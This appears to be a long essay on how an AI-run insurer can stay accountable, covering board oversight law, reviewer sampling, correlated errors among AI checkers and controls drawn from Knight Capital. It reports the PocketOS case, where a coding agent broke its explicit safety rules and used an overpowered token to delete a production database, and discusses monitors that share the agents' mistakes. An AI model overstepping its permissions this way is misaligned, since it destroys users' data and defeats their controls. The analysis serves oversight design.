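Paying valid claims on time is about as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, from the law firm Akin Gump, warns that scattered oversight at the operating level isn't enough and that a board needs a view of AI risk across the whole company. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) draws on the latest Boeing ruling to advise boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, maintain working channels for raising problems, and record what they did when a problem reached them.

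The insurer could do this with a small committee of directors, a written rule that the head of claims must report to the committee every quarter, and minutes that record the directors' questions as well as the answers. This would probably satisfy Delaware law. But some news has to reach the board sooner than the next quarterly meeting. If the agents began misreading the flood exclusion 50 times a day just after one meeting, they would wrongly refuse about 4,500 customers before the next.

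| Event | When the board should hear | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agents get one decision in 1,000 wrong, as expected | In the quarterly report, by type of claim | An average can hide a group of customers who fare much worse |
| Many refusals rest on the same misreading | Within days | The insurer is repeatedly breaking its contracts |
| A court or regulator rejects the insurer's reading of a policy | Within days | Robodebt continued for years after tribunals had ruled against averaging |
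| The agents are about to take over a new kind of decision | Before it happens | The board approved them for something else |
| An employee says that managers know of a fault and are leaving it | At once, without going through the head of claims | Managers may pass on only the good news, as Blue Bell's allegedly did |

Delaware law doesn't require these deadlines, and a board that chose slower ones in good faith would rarely be liable. The reports should also include evidence that doesn't come from the claims agents, such as complaints or a sample of refusals that someone else has reviewed. How much of this checking ten people can do is a separate problem.

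Directors also have to understand what they receive. Henderson and Smith write in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* that AI doesn't change a board's basic duty of oversight. They also report that in the first 11 months of 2025, only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed that their directors had received AI training. Some of the others may have trained directors without disclosing it.

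Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company, not to its customers. If the insurer had a single owner who was happy with the refusals, probably no one would sue the board.

### A stricter standard in Britain

British law requires more of directors, at least on paper. Under the Companies Act 2006, they must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and they can be liable for negligence without proof that they knew they were failing. A company can't exempt them from that liability in advance.

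The leading case on delegation followed the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden losses of more than £800 million while reporting profits that his superiors did not properly understand. A court disqualified three of the bank's former directors from running companies. The judge accepted that directors can delegate work, but held that they must still supervise it and keep enough knowledge of the business to do so. The insurer's board would be in much the same position if its AI agents reported excellent results that no director could explain.

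The two systems differ less in practice than these rules suggest. Shareholders rarely sue directors in Britain, where disqualification and, for financial firms, the Senior Managers regime do more to hold directors to account. British courts are also reluctant to second-guess honest business decisions.

Directors elsewhere can't transfer their responsibility to software either. Using Australian law as their example, Kourabas and Tsang (2025) conclude in *The Board Monitoring Function* that a board may get help from AI but that each director remains responsible for its decisions. The European Union's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age* that its expectations about oversight, traceability and advance risk assessment call into question courts' reasons for deferring to directors.

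### Must the board be able to overrule the software?

According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, argues that a board that delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. This fits section 141, since a board that can't change what the agents do is no longer directing the business.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* predicts that directors will eventually have little checking to do. It describes a hypothetical company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself as the tax code changes. If the software does this better than human specialists, directors could meet their duty without having a specialist check the updates. They would only have to make sure that the software remained better, perhaps just by confirming that it was up to date. The paper compares this to accountants, who are not expected to check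 a spreadsheet's arithmetic by hand.

The two positions are compatible because a board can keep a power it rarely uses. The harder question is how directors would know that the software was still better. The paper relies partly on the Graham case, which lets managers trust honest subordinates, but both an honest employee and a program can misread a policy.

An average error rate doesn't settle the question either. Suppose 1,000 customers a day make flood claims, and all 200 of the agents' daily mistakes are in those claims. The agents would then get one flood claim in five wrong. Compared with handlers who got one decision in 50 wrong, their error rate would still be 20 times lower overall, but ten times higher on flood claims. Directors who saw only the overall figure would conclude that they had nothing to check.

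Directors can use Langenbucher's power to overrule to change the agents' instructions, suspend automatic refusals for one type of claim, or return those claims to people. This would do more good than reversing individual refusals on instinct, which would probably add errors because the agents are seldom wrong. Directors need both the power to intervene and figures detailed enough to show where to use it.

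*Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach's July 2026 post on an Oxford law blog, raises a problem that affects both sides. A board approves a system for one purpose, and the system's role then changes without any update to the paperwork. At the insurer, an agent might start by summarising claim files for human handlers. Later it recommends outcomes, the handlers get used to agreeing, and eventually the company stops asking them. The agent is then deciding claims, although the board approved it only to summarise files and nobody ever proposed that it make decisions.

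Erpenbach wants boards to treat major model updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other tools as possible reasons to reconsider approval. At each review, they should ask what the system is doing now and who relies on it. This conflicts with the idea that directors might only need to confirm that software is up to date, because the latest update may have changed its behaviour.

Suppliers may update their models too often for a board to approve every change. The head of claims could decide which updates are routine, as long as the board approves any change in the decisions agents make or in who checks them. Delaware courts haven't required even this much of boards. Erpenbach treats a clean process as evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it, but in a Delaware oversight case such evidence is usually enough for directors to win.

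### Should a program sit on the board?

Martin Petrin, a company law scholar, predicted in *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019) that software would eventually replace human directors as well as managers. He thought a single program could combine the roles of a whole board, and that the line between the board and management would fade. Watson similarly thinks AI could replace tightly constrained boards with little disruption.

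The case for AI directors rests mainly on how badly human boards monitor. Kourabas and Tsang list lack of time, lack of information and board composition as long-standing obstacles that AI might ease. A program could read every refused claim on the day it was refused. It would also have no personal ties to the managers. In the Blue Bell case, one director owed his entire career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a university building after the director. Strine doubted that this director could decide impartially whether the company should sue the chief executive.

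But a program might favour managers for other reasons. In most companies, the managers it was supposed to watch would choose it, give it instructions and decide what data it receives. Enriques and Zetzsche, in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, question the prediction that technology will permanently solve the problems of corporate governance. Their "nirvana fallacy" is the habit of comparing flawed human boards with flawless machines.

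The legal objection to an all-software board is more serious. A Delaware oversight claim depends on whether directors knew that they were failing in their duty, and a program has no state of mind that a court knows how to examine. It also has no money to pay damages, and disqualifying it would achieve little if the company could install another copy. An all-software board might monitor the agents better than people do, but nobody on it would owe the duty of oversight. Legislators could move the duty to the program's supplier or to whoever appointed it, but they would have to do so expressly.

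Keeping one human director is not enough by itself. British law already allows a company to serve as a director as long as at least one other director is a natural person. A software supplier could therefore set up a company, have it appointed to the insurer's board and let a program decide how it votes. If the supplier's company and others like it held most of the seats, they could outvote the one human every time. That person would still face questions when something went wrong, and so would risk becoming Elish's moral crumple zone.

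For now, a program is more useful to the board as an adviser than as a member. The insurer's directors could commission one from a different supplier, give it direct access to refused claims and complaints, and have it report patterns to them, bypassing the head of claims. It could find the flood exclusion fault within a day, and the directors would still be liable if they knowingly ignored what it found.

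## How much can a small staff check?

If the insurer's ten employees spent all day reviewing the agents' decisions, they could check fewer than one in a hundred. That is enough to notice a common fault within a few days, but not to protect every customer from a wrong decision. Recent experiments also suggest that people miss many of the faults in the work they review, and that a second AI system often makes the same mistakes as the first.

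### What ten people can review

Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes to read a claim file and judge the agent's decision. One person could then review 140 decisions in a seven-hour day. Reviewing all 200,000 in a day would take about 1,430 people. The ten staff could review 1,400, or 0.7%, if they did no other work.

These figures depend heavily on the time spent on each case. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* repeats reports that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, ten people could sign off on all 200,000 decisions in under seven hours. The insurer could then claim that a person reviews every refusal, but such a quick review would not help the customer with the flooded kitchen.

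Even a careful sample does little for individual customers. The agents get about 200 decisions a day wrong, and 0.7% of those is one or two. The point of sampling is to find faults that recur, so that the insurer can fix them and reopen the other claims. If a fault affects a share p of decisions and reviewers check n decisions at random, their chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n decisions are free of it. With 1,400 reviews a day, the formula gives these results:

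| How common the fault is | Wrong decisions a day | Chance of catching it that day | Chance if reviewers miss half the faults they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.7% |

If reviewers miss half of the wrong decisions they check, the effect is the same as halving p. For a common fault the delay is short, since they would still have a 97% chance of catching it within five days. The rarest fault in the table would take 72 days on average to find, or 143 days if reviewers missed half. By then the agents would have made nearly 300 wrong decisions. Reviewers also have to realise that a wrong decision is part of a pattern, which usually takes more than one example.

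### Why people miss faults

People are bad at supervising reliable machines. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

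The insurer's reviewers read a new file every three minutes, so their work is less monotonous than watching a dial. But if one decision in 1,000 is wrong, each reviewer will see a wrong one only about once every seven working days.

Bainbridge's other warning, about loss of skill, applies to the insurer more directly. The first people to supervise an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would not have. Similarly, the insurer's present staff may have learned to read a flood exclusion by deciding claims, but anyone it hires in five years will have learned mainly by approving the software's decisions.

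Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift. The insurer could have its reviewers decide some claims before they see the agent's answer. This would maintain their skills and might also make them better at checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They argue that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, and recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.

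Law and policy have mostly ignored these limits. Ben Green reviewed 41 laws, policies and other official documents on government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green found that the vast majority of the research contradicted the assumption behind all three approaches, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that these policies do harm by making bad algorithms seem safe to adopt and by reducing the accountability of the people who sell or choose them.

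A ban on "solely" automated decisions is also weak because an institution can avoid it by adding a token reviewer, possibly even one who approves a refusal every 1.2 seconds.

### Two experiments from 2026

The larger of two recent experiments comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user's permission before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the command shown in one of these requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

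Anthropic ran this test to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic checker. The testers also had no real project to protect, so people guarding their own systems might do better. But the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and a misread insurance exclusion is much harder to spot. If the insurer's reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the faults they saw, their daily chance of catching the one-in-1,000 fault would fall from 75% to 17%.

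*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that was closer to the insurer's situation. Thirty-six people each did six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests didn't detect, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

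The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. These groups are small, but the result fits Bainbridge's view that supervisors need to know how to do the work themselves.

Participants also did better right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. With so few cases, the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a reviewer who has just found a fault will be more alert for only a few files.

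Participants also spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some may have spent longer because they had already found something to fix. But if slower reading helps, the insurer shouldn't hurry its reviewers. At six minutes a case, ten people could check only 700 decisions a day. If they recognised every fault instead of half, they would be just as likely to catch the one-in-1,000 fault as before, and they would make fewer mistakes about the claims they read.

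The head of claims could test her reviewers by mixing claims with known answers into their files and counting how many wrong decisions they let through. She can't learn how good they are by asking how sure they feel. Without that count, she can't tell whether a week with no faults found means the agents are working well or the reviewers are tired.

Neither experiment involved insurance staff, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Miss rates at a real insurer might be higher or lower.

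### What the EU's AI Act requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

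Article 14 sets no number of reviewers and no minimum rate at which they must catch faults. It generally doesn't require a person to look at each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew from the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, but they still missed 60% of the hidden defects. Article 14 will do more good if regulators ask for evidence that an institution's overseers find faults.

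None of this applies yet. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The briefing gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

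Even after 2027, Article 14 may not help the customer with the flooded kitchen. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, says the high-risk category in insurance covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health policies. Her claim is on a home policy, and the agent wasn't setting a price. EIOPA's guidance for other insurance AI covers human oversight but adds no new requirements, according to an article on Mondaq.

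If she lived in the EU, its data protection law, the GDPR, might help her more. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions, she can usually ask for a person to review hers. Green found a right to human intervention in 12 of 19 laws of this type. She could use that right even if a small staff never found her case among 200,000, but she would have to know that something had gone wrong.

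### Choosing which decisions to check

Since ten people can't review everything, the insurer has to decide what they look at. It could send them the decisions with the largest consequences. Canada's directive on automated decisions does this for federal agencies by requiring a person to make the final decision where the likely impact is high or very high. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they see fewer and bigger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. The plans may be worse than the commands, or more a matter of taste, so attention probably explains only part of the gap.

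Review by consequence protects a customer who claims $300,000 for a house fire, but a person might never review a $6,000 claim for a damaged kitchen. A fault that affects only small claims could continue for years. The insurer should also rank refusals by the amount the customer claimed rather than the agent's valuation, because an agent that misreads an exclusion will value the claim at zero.

A random audit includes small claims and is the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how often the agents are wrong. Over 20 working days, ten people would review 28,000 decisions and should find about 28 errors. If they missed half of them, they would report half the true error rate to the board.

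Audits work better when the insurer divides claims by type first. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 50 of the 1,000 flood claims that arrive each day. Ten people sampling from all 200,000 decisions would have a 30% chance of seeing at least one of those 50 on a given day. One person reading 140 flood claims would have a 99.9% chance, or 97% if that person missed half the faults. Nobody knows in advance which type of claim to check, so a reviewer could move to a different type each day, starting with those where the wording or the software has recently changed.

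Complaints direct reviewers to likely faults with almost no extra effort. Suppose the agents refuse 20,000 claims a day and all 200 of their errors are wrongful refusals. If 10% of the wrongly refused customers complain and 2% of the others do, the insurer gets 416 complaints a day, which three people could review. About one complaint in 21 would be justified, whereas only one decision in 1,000 would be wrong in a random sample. Each reviewer would find six or seven faults a day instead of one every seven days, which might also keep them alert.

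In this example, though, 180 of the 200 wronged customers never complain. Those who do may be the ones with more time, money or confidence. Nobody complains about a claim that the agents overpaid. An insurer can also reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. Cigna's patients reportedly received vaguely worded letters and had to go through an appeal process with further review. The insurer should therefore use each justified complaint to search for other customers with the same problem. If one customer shows that the agents misread the flood exclusion, staff can find everyone else the agents refused under it.

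### AI systems as checkers

Software can read all 20,000 refusals a day, which would take more people than the institution could afford. It can also do better than people at some kinds of checking. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse at the end of a long session. The human testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

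But a designer can describe a dangerous command in advance. Checking whether an agent has read a policy correctly means reading the policy again, and a second model may misread it in the same way. This is partly why Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius in Anthropic's shop.

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose two models judge a set of false statements. The first wrongly accepts 10% of them and the second 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same false statement only 0.5% of the time. If every statement that fools the second model also fools the first, the figure is 5%, or ten times as high. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often both are wrong together:

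p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are unrelated. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of different models. At that correlation and the error rates above, 2.1% of the false statements would get through, about four times as many as if the errors were unrelated.

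Buying the checker from a different supplier does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using classifiers that read each model's internal state instead of its answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its model family.

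Adding more AI checkers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is fairly close to asking whether a policy's wording excludes a particular flood. Because the models tended to fail on the same items, their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy.

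Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, even though people were divided on some of the items. This probably exaggerates how often the models were mistaken. But groups of people judging the same sentences were about twice as independent as the models, so hard questions don't explain the whole result.

These models are older than the ones an insurer would buy at the end of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may share more of the mistakes that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines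 AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Using a different kind of system may not avoid shared errors either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made correlated errors when grading the same work.

An AI checker is most useful when it does a different task from the first agent. Gorbett and colleagues describe asking a model about a statement and its opposite separately. If the checker agrees that an insurance exclusion covers a flood and also agrees that it doesn't, one of its answers must be wrong, and the claim should go to a person. This method won't catch a checker whose answers are consistent but wrong.

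Staff can also monitor simple counts. Suppose the agents normally refuse about 100 claims a day under the flood exclusion, give or take ten. If the agents misread the exclusion and refuse 50 more, a short program that counts refusals would raise an alarm the same day. The program doesn't interpret the policy, so it can't misread it. But it would also raise an alarm after a real flood, and it would miss a fault that had been there from the start, so someone still has to look at the claims.

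With these tools, the insurer could manage with six reviewers. Three would handle complaints, one would read the largest refusals, one would take a different type of claim each day, and one would check a random sample. An AI checker would read every refusal and send the doubtful ones to whichever reviewer had time. The random sample should include refusals that the checker approved, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes that the checker shares with the claims agents. If the reviewer checking the sample read 140 decisions a day, they would have a 94% chance of catching a fault that affects one in 1,000 decisions within 20 working days, assuming they recognised it when they saw it.

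## Which internal arrangements keep an automated institution answerable?

When a reviewer finds that the insurer's agents are misreading the flood exclusion, someone still has to stop them refusing claims, find the other affected customers and pay them. An institution can prepare for this with limits that don't rely on the software's judgement, records the agents can't alter, a tested way to stop the agents, and staff with the power to correct mistakes. The evidence is strongest for automatic limits and ways of undoing an action. Much of the rest is sensible advice that has had little testing on AI agents.

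### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 an error in its software, which was not AI, cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

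Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A count of the shares Power Peg had traded determined when it stopped. Knight moved the code for that count in 2005 and didn't test Power Peg again.

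In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing customers' orders with Power Peg. It couldn't detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

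Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

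Knight bore the losses even though none of its staff had chosen those trades. It also paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of the losses.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The insurer would make the same mistake if it corrected the flood exclusion without checking how its agents read its other exclusions.

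### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production data before anyone could have intervened. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and Jer Crane, the company's founder, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found an access token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web addresses. Crane didn't know that the token could also delete a live database.

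Railway, the company that hosted the data, kept the backups on the same storage volume, so they were lost too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at car rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the offices rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. According to the company's side of the story, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a route that deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Crane had complained that every token gave its holder full control. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but concedes that Railway's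 process didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, this token had far more power than its job needed.

### Rules for automated trading

When Knight had its accident, it was already subject to an SEC rule meant to prevent such accidents. Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) had applied to Knight since July 2011. A broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker, but it remains responsible for the whole system. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

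Certification gives a regulator someone to question, but it doesn't reveal missing controls, and it did little at Knight. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight complied, and none had noticed that its limits couldn't stop an order. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

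European rules on stopping trading go further. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. If a strategy repeats more than a preset number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. This last control closely fits Knight's accident, in which Power Peg mostly repeated the same process.

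ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single kill switch, as long as one decision can withdraw every order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member requests this and is technically unable to cancel them itself.

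These rules only partly suit insurance. A simple program can detect that an order is too large, but a wrongly refused claim looks much like a correctly refused one. Trading controls also mostly protect against doing too much. The insurer's agents failed to pay the customer whose kitchen flooded, and a cap on payments would not have prevented that harm.

### A register of obligations

Knight's limits existed on paper without any link to the systems they were supposed to control. An institution's promises can have the same problem. A register of obligations lists everything the institution owes and links each duty to the system that carries it out, a named owner and a proof that the institution has performed it. For the insurer's duty to pay valid claims, the row might look like this:

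| Entry | The 30-day duty |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Pay every valid claim within 30 days |
| Source | The customer's policy, and any law on prompt payment |
| Systems | Claims agents decide; a separate program sends the money |
| Named owner | The head of claims, or her named deputy when she is away |
| Proof of payment | The bank's confirmation, matched to the date the claim arrived |
| Proof for refusals | The share of refusals that reviewers overturn, by type of claim |
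| Early warning | On day 20, any claim still undecided or unpaid goes to a person |
| If the system stops | The previous version of the software, then provisional payment of small claims |
| Who can correct an error | A complaints reviewer with power to order payment |

The entry on refusals is easy to leave out. The duty covers only valid claims, and the agents decide which claims are valid. If the insurer measured only how quickly it paid the claims its agents accepted, it could report perfect performance even if they had wrongly refused the claim from the customer with the flooded kitchen.

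The register is most useful for finding duties that nobody is performing. If the row for checking how agents read exclusions has no owner, the insurer has found a gap in active responsibility before it harms anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public registry that would tie each AI agent to an identified legal person, so that someone harmed by an agent could find out whom to sue. That registry wouldn't reveal a duty that no agent or person carries out, because it would list agents rather than duties.

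Registers go out of date quickly. Knight's written description of its trading controls left out a major source of its orders, and staff were still adding systems to it a year after the deadline. Correcting the document left reviewers less time to examine the controls. The insurer could reduce this problem by withholding live access from each agent until it is listed in the register. Naming an owner also achieves little if she lacks the authority, information, time and staff to act.

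### Limits on an agent's authority

Human employees usually have written limits on what they can spend or sign. An AI agent needs limits too, but writing them into its instructions is not enough. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". A token without permission to delete would have protected the database whatever the agent tried to do.

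Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The agency prefers access controls that make an action impossible over prompts that forbid it. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, for a limited time, and shouldn't be able to pass its permissions on. Employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

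An automated institution needs limits on totals as well as on single actions. Suppose each of an insurer's agents may pay up to $10,000 on a claim. With 180,000 payments a day, the agents could pay out $1.8 billion daily without breaking that limit. If the usual daily total is $180 million, the payment program could stop at $250 million and wait for a person. It should also add up payments on the same claim, so that an agent can't get around the limit by paying $15,000 in two halves.

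The customers need a limit on refusals. The insurer could block further automatic refusals under the flood exclusion once there have been 130 in a day, up from the usual 100 or so. A real flood would also trigger the limit, but a person would then review the claims when many customers needed the money.

This approach depends on knowing every route an agent can take. PocketOS, for example, had not meant to give its agent the token. IMDA also admits that current identity management systems work poorly when one agent creates others or acts for several people with different permissions. The insurer can avoid some of that difficulty by barring its claims agents from creating other agents.

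### Separating duties between agents

Accountants have long separated the person who approves a payment from the person who makes it, so that stealing money takes two people. An automated insurer can do something similar by giving each agent its own credentials. The claims agent can approve a payment but not send it, the payment program can send only approved amounts, and neither can change its own limits or delete its records.

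Separating two agents' powers works even if both run on the same model. A claims agent without access to the bank account can't send money, however badly it reasons. But separating their powers doesn't give the agents independent judgement. If the first agent misreads a policy's flood exclusion and passes its summary to the second, the second may never see the wording that would reveal the mistake. The second agent should receive the original documents instead.

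The EU's trading rules require separation between people and between computer systems. Someone independent of the trader must also watch the algorithm, and a firm must test algorithms separately from its live systems. PocketOS's agent was supposed to work in a test environment, but a token gave it access to systems outside that environment.

### Approval and delay

Some acts are serious enough that a person should approve them first. IMDA's examples include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending messages. The insurer's ten staff couldn't approve every letter and payment, as a literal reading would require. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale, so an institution has to choose which acts need a person's approval.

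IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells business automation, decided how much its AI agent could do alone. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed repair. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. IMDA's account shows that the scheme is workable, but not whether it is safe, because it doesn't give the agent's error rate.

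At the insurer, a person might have to approve changes to the agents' instructions, new access to data, payments above $50,000 and refusals of claims above that amount. Knight needed this kind of approval when its technician copied the new code. According to the SEC, a written procedure for a simple double-check could have prevented the accident.

Approvals become less reliable when people face many requests, as Anthropic's testers did. To guard against this, IMDA suggests tracking how often staff overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

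A delay can be better than a required approval because it doesn't need a person's attention every time. The insurer has 30 days to pay, so it could hold each refusal letter for 24 hours before sending it. If the count of flood refusals jumped that day, staff could cancel the letters before any customer saw one. A delay doesn't help if nobody is monitoring the system during it. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so someone has to receive the alerts at weekends.

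### Records that can explain a decision

An insurer's records are good enough if someone who wasn't involved can use them to work out why its AI agent refused a customer's claim. That person needs the documents the agent saw, the policy wording, the versions of the model and its instructions, each tool the agent used, its original answer and the limits that applied. Running the claim again later is a poor substitute, because the model can give a different answer the second time and its supplier may have withdrawn it.

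Asking the agent what it did is also a poor substitute for a log. When Crane asked, PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession. It may be accurate, but the agent wrote it afterward, in reply to an angry customer, and the log of the command it sent is much stronger evidence.

Records should cover changes to the software as well as individual decisions. The EU's trading rules require a firm to record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. With such a record, the insurer could match the day the wrongful refusals began to the update that caused them, then find every customer affected since. Delaware's draft bill for companies managed by an AI agent also includes a duty to keep records.

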